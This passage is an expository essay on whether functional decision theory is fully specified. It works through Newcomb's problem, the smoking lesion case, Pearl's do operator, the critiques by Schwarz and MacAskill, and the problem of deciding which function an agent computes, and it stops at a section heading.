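# Is functional decision theory fully worked out, or still a sketch?

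## Functional decision theory and the charge that it is unfinished

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice that Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Benjamin Levinstein set out in two 2017 papers. Like any decision theory, it is a rule for working out what an agent ought to do from what she believes and wants. Its two older and better established rivals are causal decision theory (CDT), the view that one should choose the act that would cause the best results, and evidential decision theory (EDT), the view that one should choose the act that is the best news about the results. A follower of FDT thinks of herself as computing a mathematical function, her decision function, which takes in her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. She chooses whichever output of that function would have the best results.

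This usually amounts to much the same thing as following CDT. The two differ when something else also computes the agent's function or tracks it closely, such as a copy of her or someone very good at predicting her. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) summarizes the rule as choosing the output with the best effects "across all instances of that algorithm". It is an exchange with Soares published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety nonprofit where he and Yudkowsky developed the theory.

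Some philosophers think this rule gives bad advice. Some also think it isn't yet a rule, because its inventors haven't defined the function or what it means to suppose that a function returned something other than its actual output.

### Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma

The standard test case comes from the physicist William Newcomb, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give it with these numbers. An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes, or take B alone and leave the $1,000 behind. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time in the past has already guessed what she will do, and put the million in B if and only if she guessed that the agent would leave A. The predictor has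 since left, and B is now full or empty. (Dollars stand in for utility, that is, for how much the agent wants each outcome.)

An evidential decision theorist takes only box B, because learning that she had left the $1,000 would make her almost certain that B was full.

A causal decision theorist takes both boxes. If B is full, both boxes are worth $1,001,000 and B alone $1,000,000. If B is empty, both are worth $1,000 and B alone nothing. Either way, she gets $1,000 more by taking both, and nothing she does now can change whether B is full. Decision theorists call this dominance reasoning. But people who reason this way nearly always find B empty. Causal decision theorists usually reply that the predictor has set out to reward irrational people, and that a rational person shouldn't be embarrassed to end up with less money.

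The follower of FDT takes only box B, as the evidential theorist does, but her reasoning is closer to the causal theorist's. To predict her so well, the predictor must have some accurate representation of how she decides. It would therefore have filled B if her decision function returned "only B" and left B empty if it returned "both boxes". She prefers the first outcome, so her function returns "only B".

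The twin prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as Newcomb's problem but no predictor. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. They know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations, but neither can influence the other. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000; if only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. David Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem have the same structure.

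| | Predictor foresaw one box / twin cooperates | Predictor foresaw two boxes / twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only B / cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both / defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The causal theorist defects because defecting earns her $1,000 more than cooperating, whatever her twin does. Her twin reasons the same way, so they leave with $1,000 each. The evidential theorist cooperates because her cooperation is good evidence that her twin cooperates too. An agent following FDT notices that the same reasoning is happening in both rooms and asks which conclusion would be best. If the reasoning ends in "cooperate", both twins cooperate, so she cooperates.

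### One formula, three kinds of supposition

All three theories tell an agent to maximise expected utility. For each act, she lists the possible outcomes, gives each a probability on the supposition that she performs the act, multiplies that probability by the outcome's utility, and adds up the products:

EU(a) = Σ P(o, supposing a) × U(o)

Here a is the act, and the sum runs over the outcomes o. She then performs the act with the highest total. Yudkowsky and Soares adapt this common form from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and they follow the philosopher James Joyce in holding that decision theories disagree only about how to fill in the probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* makes the similar point that the probabilities depend on the option, and that the question is whether this dependence is causal or merely evidential.

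Newcomb's problem shows how much turns on this. For an evidential theorist, supposing an act means adding it to her beliefs, as if she had just learned of it. P is then ordinary conditional probability. Taking only B is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first sum, which must be a slip, since they get $990,000 from the same numbers when they work out the case for FDT.)

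A causal theorist evaluates an act by supposing that she performs it and that everything the act doesn't cause stays the same. If p is the probability that box B is full, taking only B is worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is.

Under FDT, the agent supposes "my decision function returns 'only B'" rather than "I take only B", and she lets the prediction vary with that output. The totals are again $990,000 and $11,000, the same as EDT's, so telling the two theories apart requires a different kind of case.

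### Causal graphs and the do operator

That case is the smoking lesion, set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause lung cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and, separately, gives 99% of those who have it a fatal cancer; people without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. She must decide whether to smoke without knowing whether she has the lesion.

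A causal graph for this needs three nodes, one for each variable, with arrows running from causes to effects:

Smoking ← Lesion → Cancer

No arrow runs from smoking to cancer. The two go together only because the lesion stands behind both.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, devised an operation on such graphs that separates what an act causes from what it is evidence for. He writes it do(variable = value). To carry out do(Smoking = yes), one cuts every arrow that points into Smoking, so that the lesion no longer affects it. One then sets Smoking to "yes" and follows the arrows out of it to recompute everything downstream. Everything else keeps its previous probability. In this graph nothing is downstream of Smoking, so the probability of cancer does not change.

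Suppose, with made-up numbers, that half of all people have the lesion, that 90% of those with it smoke, and that 10% of those without it do. Someone who learns that the agent smokes should then be 90% confident that she has the lesion, which puts her chance of cancer at 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 89.2%. If she refrains, the chance is 10.8%. Smoking is therefore worth $109,000 and refraining $892,000, so a simple evidential theorist refrains. Under the do operator, the chance of cancer is 50% either way. Smoking is then worth $501,000 and refraining $500,000, so a causal theorist smokes. Most people find the causal answer more sensible, though some defenders of EDT have refined versions of their theory on which the agent also smokes.

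Yudkowsky and Soares use the same operator for FDT but apply it at a different node. For a causal theorist, the graph of Newcomb's problem has the agent's predisposition at the top, with one arrow to her act and another to the prediction, which determines what is in box B. Applying do to the act doesn't change what is in the box. In FDT's graph, the top node is the output of the agent's decision function. Setting that node changes both the act and the prediction, so the agent one-boxes. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion doesn't model anyone's reasoning, so there is no arrow to it from the decision function, and the agent smokes. Gibbard and Harper had argued that no rational agent could consistently choose both to one-box and to smoke. FDT recommends both from a single rule, which is a large part of its appeal.

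It also means that the theory's recommendation depends mostly on which arrows are in the graph. In Newcomb's problem, the agent takes one box if an arrow runs from the decision function to the prediction, and two if it doesn't.

### From forum post to journal article

The idea went through several versions before it reached a journal. In August 2009 Wei Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* on the forum LessWrong. He described an agent who views the world as a program that calls her own decision algorithm as a subroutine, and who asks what would follow from one output rather than another. This became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai noted that an agent can't be certain what follows logically from her choice, and he used a "mathematical intuition subroutine" as a placeholder until someone worked out how to handle that uncertainty. Yudkowsky had been developing a related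 idea, which he set out at length in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), with diagrams that represent the decision-maker as a computation. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2015) identified logical counterfactuals, claims about what would be so if some false mathematical statement were true, as a path for future research. Two papers introduced FDT under its present name in 2017, the one by Yudkowsky and Soares and *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which Soares and Levinstein (2017) presented at the Formal Epistemology Workshop in Seattle. MIRI's announcement of the second paper, *New paper*, describes FDT as the successor to timeless decision theory, a generalisation of UDT, and an "umbrella category" meant to carry fewer philosophical commitments. The *Journal of Philosophy* published a revised version of the second paper in May 2020 (Levinstein and Soares 2020).

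### The charge

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, refereed the Yudkowsky and Soares paper for a philosophy journal. He recommended major revisions and another round of review, but the editors rejected the paper. He later published an edited version of his report online as *On Functional Decision Theory*. In a May 2020 comment beneath it, he listed his claims: that FDT is counter-intuitive, that the arguments for it had not persuaded him, and that the theory was "formally underdeveloped" and badly presented in the paper he read.

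Schwarz's formal complaint is mostly about FDT's supposition that a decision function returns an output other than its actual one. What a function returns for a given input is a mathematical fact. If an agent's decision function returns "only B", then the supposition that it returned "both boxes" is false in every possible world, just as "6288 + 1048 = 7000" is. Philosophers call a conditional whose "if" clause is impossible a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that FDT needs counterpossibles, but they do not say how to compute the probability of an outcome under one. Schwarz writes that he knows of no good models for supposing impossible propositions.

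The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar complaint in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines a predictor who goes by nationality, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. She isn't running the agent's algorithm or anything like it, so it is unclear whether her prediction depends on the agent's decision function in the sense FDT requires. Yudkowsky and Soares call the required relation subjunctive dependence, which holds between a function's output and whatever would differ if that output differed. MacAskill calls FDT "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note" because, without an account of that "would", nobody can check whether the relation holds in this case, and therefore whether to one-box.

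FDT's proponents concede much of this. Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT is that it lacks a satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning. They call working out the structure of subjunctive dependence from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. The preprint of the journal version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* says that there is as yet no full theory of counterlogicals (another name for these impossible suppositions) or of similarity between functions, and that FDT needs one unless somebody finds another way to specify it. The 2017 abstract included a sentence about what a full specification would require, but the abstract on the journal's website omits it.

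Both sides accept that something is missing, but they disagree about how much it matters. Yudkowsky and Soares think the difficulty is "technical rather than philosophical", and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be impossible. Levinstein and Soares add that in every problem they discuss, it is clear what depends on what. MacAskill thinks the trouble is much more serious than an open problem because it leaves FDT without definite advice even in the examples meant to motivate it.

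The charge that FDT is unfinished is easy to confuse with the complaint that it gives wrong advice, partly because the same two critics, Schwarz and MacAskill, make both. Schwarz takes FDT to recommend refusing to pay a blackmailer who wants $1, once, to keep a ruinous secret, and he finds that insane. In MacAskill's case, Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb that will burn her to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times ran a simulation of the agent, predicted that she would take Right, and so put the bomb in Left. MacAskill says that under FDT she should take Left, because if her algorithm returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too, and there would have been no bomb.

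Bomb is a different kind of objection, whether or not it succeeds, because a theory can be well defined and still be terrible. Yudkowsky and Soares mention "alphabetical decision theory", the rule of always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet, which is fully specified but which nobody should follow. A theory can also be right in outline while one of its central terms is still undefined.

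The two complaints are in some tension. Using Bomb against FDT requires granting that FDT has a definite verdict there, and MacAskill supports this by stipulating that the predictor ran a simulation. But he argues later in the same note that even a simulation doesn't settle which algorithm a physical process is running, because that depends on how one interprets its outputs. If that is right, it's no longer clear that FDT recommends taking Left. He could still combine the complaints into a dilemma in which FDT's defenders either fix the interpretation and have to accept the theory's verdict in Bomb, or leave it open and get no advice about the case.

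## The published formula and what it takes as given

Yudkowsky and Soares give two formulas for FDT. The first contains an operation they can't define. The second replaces that operation with Pearl's do operator, which is well defined, but an agent can use it only if she already has a diagram of what depends on what. Much of the disagreement about whether FDT is finished is about whether this replacement is justified.

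### The "true" operator

In their notation, a causal theorist picks the act a that maximises E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x). V is the utility of the outcome, E(V | ...) is the average value of V supposing whatever follows the bar, and "Obs = x" means that the agent has observed x. The do operator here sets a physical event, the agent's act.

A follower of FDT has to set a mathematical fact instead, namely what her decision function returns, so her beliefs have to cover mathematical facts. Yudkowsky and Soares give her a variable for the sum 6288 + 1048, which should have most of its probability on 7336, and another for the output of FDT when it runs on her own beliefs and observations. They then introduce an operator, true(φ), which takes a logical sentence φ and changes her probabilities to fit a scenario in which φ holds. With it she could ask how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if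 the twin prime conjecture were false. (Both are famous conjectures about prime numbers.) The formula is:

FDT*(P, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | true(FDT(P, x) = a))

P is the agent's probability distribution. For each act, the agent supposes that FDT returns that act given her beliefs and observations. She then picks the act with the best expected results under that supposition.

This would be a complete theory if somebody could say what true(φ) does to every other variable in P. Yudkowsky and Soares write that it isn't clear how to define the operator, and add, "Fortunately, we don't have to." In a footnote, they mention that some proponents of FDT hope to find a way to condition on logical facts instead, much as an evidential theorist conditions on acts. But the usual definition of the probability of A given B divides by the probability of B, which is zero if the agent has ruled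 B out. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have no formal definition that works for false logical sentences.

### The formula they adopt

Their official version uses Pearl's operator:

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The new element is G, the dependence graph. CDT only needs a graph of what causes what, but G must also show how physical events depend on logical and mathematical facts, such as how a prediction depends on the output of the agent's decision function. Once the agent has G, she can apply the do operator mechanically to suppose that FDT returned "only B".

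"FDT(P, G, x)" appears on both sides of the formula. On the left it is the act the agent chooses, and on the right it is the name of a node in her graph. To mark the difference, the paper underlines the P, G and x on the right, which means that their values go into the node's name. (If x is 3, then "Z" followed by an underlined x names the variable Z3.) The node's name therefore includes the agent's whole model of the world, and that model includes the node.

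An agent can work out FDT's output without already knowing it, so the calculation isn't circular, though it looks that way. She uses a variable to stand for the output, tries each act as its value, and compares the results.

A model containing a full copy of itself would also have to contain a copy of the copy, and so on forever. Yudkowsky and Soares answer this objection with the second recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. The theorem is roughly that for any computable operation on program texts, there is a program that performs the operation on its own text. Programmers call the technique behind it quining. The program stores a template with a gap and, when it needs its full text, fills the gap with a quoted copy of the template. It therefore never has to store a complete copy of itself. An agent can refer to her own model in the same way.

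So the self-reference is harmless, but Kleene's theorem only gives her a correctly labelled node. It doesn't help determine which arrows should leave that node.

### Newcomb's problem, step by step

Yudkowsky and Soares call their FDT agent Fiona. Her graph for Newcomb's problem comes to this, if we leave out x because she observes nothing relevant before choosing:

FDT(P, G) → Act → Outcome

FDT(P, G) → Prediction → Box B → Outcome

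Accurate → Prediction

"Accurate" is a variable for whether the predictor gets it right this time, and it has a 99% chance of being true.

To evaluate one-boxing, Fiona sets the FDT node to "only B". Her act then becomes "only B", and so does the prediction if the predictor is accurate, so box B has a 99% chance of being full. The expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.

To evaluate two-boxing, Fiona sets the node to "both". Her act becomes "both", and there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw this and left B empty. The expected value is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. This is less than the expected value of one-boxing, so she takes only B.

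If we delete the arrow from the FDT node to the prediction and change nothing else, box B has the same chance of being full whichever output Fiona supposes, so two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead and she takes both boxes. The predictor's 99% accuracy matters very little, because with the arrow in place, one-boxing wins if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. The arrow therefore determines the answer here, and someone has to draw it before applying the formula.

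The smoking lesion problem illustrates this. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a causal theorist can turn her model of Newcomb's problem into a model of the smoking lesion just by renaming the variables. "Predisposition" becomes "lesion", "prediction" becomes "cancer", and every probability stays the same. Fiona, who uses FDT, needs a different graph, because the prediction depends on FDT's output and the cancer doesn't. That is surely right, but it is a judgement Yudkowsky and Soares make themselves, not one the formula supplies.

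Statistics can't replace that judgement. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, the agent has blue eyes, and the predictor bases its prediction only on eye colour. This predictor could have as good a record as the usual one, but Levinstein and Soares say that an FDT agent who knows the setup should take both boxes, since her algorithm doesn't influence the prediction.

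### What an observation does

A causal theorist conditions on what she sees, giving probability zero to anything incompatible with it. Fiona instead uses her observation to select which node to set in her graph. The graph has a separate node for what FDT returns for each possible observation.

This matters in the transparent Newcomb problem, where Fiona can see into both boxes before she chooses. The predictor puts the million in box B if and only if she predicted that Fiona would take only B on seeing it full. Suppose Fiona sees the million. She sets the node for "what FDT returns on seeing a full box". Let q be the probability that Fiona would take both boxes if B were empty.

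- If the node says "only B", the predictor gets this right 99% of the time and Fiona receives $1,000,000. In the other 1% of cases B is empty and she receives $1,000 with probability q. The total is $990,000 + $10q.
- If the node says "both", the predictor leaves B empty 99% of the time, which is worth $1,000 with probability q. In the other 1% of cases B is full and she takes $1,001,000. The total is $10,010 + $990q, which is at most $11,000.

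So she leaves the $1,000 behind. At no point in the calculation does she use the fact that the box in front of her is full. (The expression that Yudkowsky and Soares print for this step still contains "Obs = full". It must be a leftover from the CDT version, because conditioning on a full box would make taking both worth $1,000 more.)

In two footnotes, they say that they prefer another formalisation. In it, the agent sets a single node to a policy, which is a rule that assigns an act to every observation she might make, and then looks up the act for what she has seen. They leave this version out to keep the exposition simple and because, as far as they can tell, the difference matters only in problems with several agents. The journal manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* similarly says in a footnote that the version its authors favour has "a few more important differences" from CDT.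 The published equations are therefore a simplified stand-in for the theory these authors hold.

### What the authors concede

Pearl worked out in detail how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares have no such method for the rest of G, which is what they mean by the largest open problem in the study of FDT. They also say it isn't clear that anyone can construct these graphs satisfactorily "within Pearl's framework". If nobody can, the do operator might be the wrong operator, and the theory would have to go back to looking for something like true(φ).

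They therefore conclude that FDT yields a concrete step-by-step procedure if it is given a probabilistic model of the world and a theory of how the world would differ if the FDT function had different outputs. This is correct, and the procedure is as definite as CDT's, which also takes a graph as given. But the theory of how the world would differ is most of what the critics say is missing.

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares ask for a non-trivial theory of logical counterfactuals and a theory of algorithmic similarity, in a sentence that is identical in the abstracts of the 2017 conference version and the journal manuscript. They add in the manuscript's conclusion that, without an account of reasoning under uncertainty about tautologies and contradictions, FDT "will remain underspecified in important respects". Similarity matters because most predictors don't run an exact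 copy of the agent. If a predictor runs a decent but imperfect approximation of her, Levinstein and Soares want the two outputs to vary together, but they have no general account of how close the approximation must be.

They do allow for an agent who isn't sure which graph is right. She gives each candidate graph a probability, works out the value of an act under each, and takes the weighted average:

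U(a) = Σ P(Gᵢ) × [the value of a according to Gᵢ]

Suppose that in Newcomb's problem an FDT agent is unsure whether the correct graph has an arrow to the prediction. One-boxing is $979,000 better if it does and $1,000 worse if it doesn't, so she should one-box if she gives the arrow a probability of at least just over 0.1%. She can therefore act sensibly without being certain about G. But there must still be a fact about which graph is correct, or it's unclear what she is assigning probabilities to.

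Levinstein and Soares set this complication aside, saying that each of their cases determines a unique graph. Murder Lesion, one of their cases, taken from Joyce, casts some doubt on this. An agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes them bolder but also makes their hands shake. People with the lesion usually shoot and always miss, which is worth −30. People without it rarely shoot but always hit when they do, which is worth 10. Not shooting is worth 0.

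FDT can't use the obvious graph, which has an arrow from the lesion to the agent's decision, because a fixed function with fixed inputs has the same output whether or not anybody has a lesion. The lesion must influence her act by some other route, which the problem leaves unspecified. Levinstein and Soares suppose that she has one of two flawed algorithms, each of which ignores FDT's recommendation with some probability and follows it otherwise. The lesion affects which algorithm she has but not how often she follows FDT. When she does follow it, shooting has an expected value of 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so FDT recommends shooting.

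They acknowledge that filling in the details differently could change the correct answer, and they attribute this to the case being underspecified. That seems fair, but they also grant that a causal theorist could accept the story as it stands. So FDT needs more information than CDT before it gives any advice, and here they had to make up the extra details.

### Supposing the act, or supposing that FDT recommends it

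Schwarz's first complaint in *On Functional Decision Theory* is that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between asking what would happen if the agent performed an act and what would happen if FDT recommended it. The general formula for expected utility, which they use to compare all three theories, is about performing the act, while their formula with the FDT node is about the recommendation.

If they really mean the act, Schwarz says, then FDT is a special case of CDT as Gibbard, Harper, Joyce and others conceive it, since these philosophers also evaluate an act by what would be so if the agent performed it. FDT would just add an odd view about what would be so. Take the transparent Newcomb problem again, but with box B visibly empty. What would you get if you took only B? The natural answer in English is "an empty box". To hold that you would get a million, Yudkowsky and Soares would need an argument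 about what such sentences mean, and the long-run winnings of FDT agents have no bearing on that. (Schwarz allows that the other reading may be available if the predictor is very reliable.)

He then uses a blackmail case to show that they can't mean the act. Donald has committed an indiscretion and Stormy could expose him, though doing so would hurt her too. She will blackmail him only if she expects him to pay. If FDT recommends refusing, Stormy probably foresees this and leaves Donald alone, so he has no demand to refuse. FDT therefore scores refusing highly because of situations in which Donald never refuses, but supposing that he refuses would rule those situations out.

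Yudkowsky and Soares have a similar case with numbers in it. A blackmailer will ruin Fiona, at a cost of $1,000,000, unless Fiona pays her $1,000. She sends the threat only if she predicts that Fiona will pay, and there is a 0.09% chance that she wrongly predicts this of someone who would refuse. Fiona is holding the letter. If she supposes that FDT returns "refuse" on seeing such a letter, her expected loss is 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900, which is better than losing $1,000, so she refuses. If she supposes the act of refusing, with the letter in her hand, her loss is $1,000,000. (They add that Fiona would pay if the chance of error were 0.011%. They must mean 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing would cost her only $110.)

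Schwarz proposes dropping the claims about acts and saying instead that the agent supposes that FDT outputs A in the problem at hand. The formula with the FDT node already has her suppose this, so the complaint is mainly about the exposition around the formula. I still think it is more than a quibble, for two reasons.

Joyce proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions will act as if she were maximising expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares say that this theorem covers FDT as well as CDT. But as Schwarz points out, the theorem assumes that the agent performs an act under the supposition used to evaluate it, and in blackmail cases she doesn't perform the act under FDT's supposition. So Joyce's theorem can't simply be applied to FDT, though another theorem may cover it.

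The other reason is that the slide can lead to wrong sums. In XOR Blackmail, an agent's house may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor sends her a letter demanding $1,000 if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. The journal manuscript of *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives the value of paying as −$1,001,000 × P(termites) − $1,000 × P(no termites). But if her algorithm returns "pay", no letter comes when there are termites, so she pays nothing in that case and the first figure should be −$1,000,000. Levinstein and Soares counted the cost of the act of paying instead of what follows from the recommendation to pay. They are still right that refusing is the better option.

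### An evolutionary model

FDT can produce useful results once someone supplies the structure. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) simulated a population of agents who play the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Two cooperators get 7 points each and two defectors get 4 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator 1.

The population starts with equal numbers of three types. Defectors always defect, as CDT agents would in a one-off game. Cooperators always cooperate. FDT agents use the formula. Before each game, every player receives a signal of her opponent's type. The signal is right 90% of the time and otherwise indicates one of the other two types at random.

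Suppose an FDT agent receives a signal that her opponent is also an FDT agent. The signal has a 90% chance of being correct, and if it is, there is a 90% chance that the opponent has received the same signal about her. In that case both are computing the same function on the same input, so when she supposes that it returns "cooperate", she supposes that they both cooperate. Given that FDT agents defect on the other two signals, cooperating is worth about 6.2 points and defecting about 4.3, so she cooperates. If her signal is "Defector" or "Cooperator", her opponent's act probably doesn't depend on hers, so she defects.

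In the first generation, FDT agents averaged 6.8 points, Defectors 6.1 and Cooperators 3.1. Topper then ran the model for 750 generations with 10,000 agents, in which high scorers tended to multiply and low scorers to die off, and FDT agents took over. They also took over when they started as about 10% of the population and Defectors as the other 90%, but only if Topper let a few agents change type at random in each generation. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents calculated that cooperating wouldn't benefit them and behaved just like Defectors.

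The formula is useful here because it shows how accurate a signal has to be before the agents should trust it. But the simulation is weaker evidence for FDT as a general theory, because any agent who cooperated on an "FDT" signal and defected otherwise would have scored the same at 90% accuracy, whatever her reasons. Topper also says that no method currently exists for detecting the relevant dependencies from raw data. The model doesn't need one because it assumes that FDT agents who receive the same signal make the same choice.

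Topper treats imperfect twins in a similar way. If two players' decisions are 80% correlated, an agent who supposes that she cooperates assumes an 80% chance that her opponent does too. Cooperating is then worth 5.8 points and defecting 5.2, and cooperating stays better as long as the correlation is above 75%. The 80% takes the place of the theory of algorithmic similarity that Levinstein and Soares say they lack. It has to measure how far the two players are computing the same function, because if it were only a correlation, FDT would tell people to avoid smoking in the lesion case. In the simulation, Topper determines this similarity by giving each agent a type.

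## Which function the agent computes, and who else computes it

Topper's simulated agents were labeled, so it was always clear which of them were computing the same function. Agents outside a simulation have no such labels, yet before Fiona can apply FDT, she has to know which function she is computing and what else in the world computes it. The theory's main texts are imprecise about both.

Yudkowsky and Soares define subjunctive dependence by saying that when two physical systems are "computing the same function", the behaviour of both depends on that function. For example, two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, even if their designs differ. So would a calculator built on the far side of the universe by aliens who had discovered arithmetic for themselves. But if a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither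 colour depends on the other, since the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the owner in Paris had bought a green one.

### Functions, algorithms, programs and processes

In mathematics, a function is a set of pairs that matches each input with one output. Addition, for example, pairs the input (6288, 1048) with the output 7336. An algorithm is a step-by-step method for getting from the input to the output, such as adding column by column and carrying the one. A program is an algorithm written in some language. A physical process is a particular machine or brain carrying out the steps on a particular occasion.

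Yudkowsky and Soares call Fiona's decision function "a collection of rules and methods", which sounds more like an algorithm than a mathematical function. Elsewhere they write of her "decision procedure", her "decision process" and "the FDT algorithm". *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes multiple implementations of the same mathematical function, while MacAskill's criticisms are about algorithms. Whether these terms mean a function or an algorithm changes who counts as Fiona's twin.

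Suppose Fiona is disposed to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and she plays against a machine that always cooperates, whatever the game and whoever the opponent. The machine's output matches hers, but it would cooperate even if she defected, and she would then leave with $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. So she shouldn't treat the machine as computing the same function she does. She should treat her psychological twin that way, and also a twin who always reaches the same conclusions by a different method, because calculators of different designs are supposed to count as computing the same function.

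| What has to match | Machine that always cooperates | Twin with a different method | Exact twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output on this one input | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Outputs on all inputs (function) | Doesn't count | Counts | Counts |
| Steps (algorithm) | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Text (program) | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts, if the language is the same |
| Particular event (physical process) | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

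Only the function, taken over all inputs, gives the right answer in every column. (The bottom row is roughly the causal theorist's view. Yudkowsky and Soares borrow a distinction from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, on which the word "the" printed twice is one type with two tokens. A causal theorist supposes a change in the token, this act of hers, and a follower of FDT supposes a change in the type.)

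Requiring a match on all inputs is too strict for most predictors. Someone might reliably predict what Fiona will do with two boxes but have no idea what she would order for lunch, and so not compute her whole function. To count this predictor as computing the same function as Fiona, we have to compare them only on inputs that involve boxes. But if we narrow the inputs to just the present game, the machine that always cooperates counts too. The right range must lie somewhere in between, and the definition gives no way to find it.

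The formula adds another difficulty. Fiona's node stands for what FDT returns on one set of beliefs, one graph and one observation. This is a single value, just as 6288 + 1048 is the single value 7336. But 7000 + 336 is also 7336. If Fiona supposed that 6288 + 1048 came to something else, she presumably wouldn't suppose that 7000 + 336 did too. So she has to distinguish the two sums by something other than their value, such as how one works them out, and this reintroduces algorithms.

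Coincidences are also awkward for Yudkowsky and Soares's definition. A machine could look up its move in a printed table that gives Fiona's own answer to every problem she could face. If somebody compiled the table by studying Fiona, the entry for this game would have been "defect" if she had been disposed to defect. If a random process happened to print the same table, the entry would have been "cooperate" regardless of her disposition. Both tables give the same function, so by the letter of the definition both machines depend on it, although the random table seems a lot like the pink calculators.

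Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to have settled this. They say that the predictor in Newcomb's problem is "not literally implementing" the agent's function but has an accurate mental representation of it, so the definition must somehow cover such representations too. In a footnote, they remain agnostic about the metaphysical status of computations. They add that they introduce a shared logical object only to simplify the exposition, and could have said instead that the decision-makers depend on each other. This reasonably avoids a debate about whether functions exist, but Fiona still can't tell from it which decision-makers depend on each other.

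### The two calculators

MacAskill thinks the problem is worse than loose wording. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he argues that there is no objective fact about whether two physical processes are running the same algorithm. His argument comes to this:

1. What FDT recommends in Newcomb's problem depends on whether the predictor ran the agent's algorithm or a representation of it.
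2. Which algorithm a physical process runs depends on how one interprets its inputs and outputs.
3. Nothing about the process itself makes one interpretation the correct one, so the choice is arbitrary.
4. There is therefore no fact about whether the predictor ran the agent's algorithm. The agent should take one box on one interpretation and both boxes on another.

MacAskill supports the middle steps with an example. A calculator from a foreign land is identical to an ordinary one of ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours wouldn't. Asked for 6288 + 1048, it shows −7336. If "−" means in that country what it means here, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign, so the two machines run different algorithms. But if people there use "−" to mark a positive number, the machines run the same algorithm in different notations. He says that all we have are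 two physical processes, and that there is no deeper fact about which description is right.

He may be right about that, but the calculator example doesn't establish his conclusion. Suppose that 6288 + 1048 had come to 7000. Our calculator would show 7000 and the foreign one would show −7000, whether we say that the foreign machine computes the sum in unusual notation or that it computes the sum and reverses its sign. The choice of interpretation affects whether the two machines count as computing the same function, but not what would appear on each screen.

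The same goes for a predictor who simulates Fiona. Suppose the simulation prints "1" when the simulated Fiona takes one box and "2" when she takes both, and the predictor fills box B if the printout is "1". If someone interprets "1" as "both", then the simulation computes the opposite of Fiona's function, and the predictor fills the box whenever this opposite function returns "both". That is still whenever Fiona takes one box, so she should still take one box.

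With this defence, the definition can no longer require that two systems compute the same function. It has to allow one function's output to depend on another's, as a sum with its sign reversed depends on the sum. MacAskill anticipates this reply and says in a parenthesis that he believes the same problem would affect it, but he gives no example, and the calculators aren't an example of that.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a blog post of July 2026, makes a similar reply with a definition. Take two functions, f and g. Suppose that some reversible relabelling φ turns f's inputs into g's inputs and f's outputs into g's outputs. The functions are isomorphic, meaning that they have the same structure, if

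φ(f(x)) = g(φ(x))

for the inputs that matter. In words, one gets the same result by running f and relabelling its answer as by relabelling the question and running g. For the calculators, φ leaves the inputs alone and flips the sign of the output. They are therefore isomorphic, whatever anyone in the foreign land means by "−". One of the comments beneath MacAskill's note had made the same point with a simulation that outputs "deux boîtes" where the agent says "two-box".

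The relabelling also has to work for a range of inputs. If it only had to work for one, we could relabel the output of anything as "one-box". Philosophers of mind have worked on a version of this problem for decades.

### Walls, rocks and what would have happened

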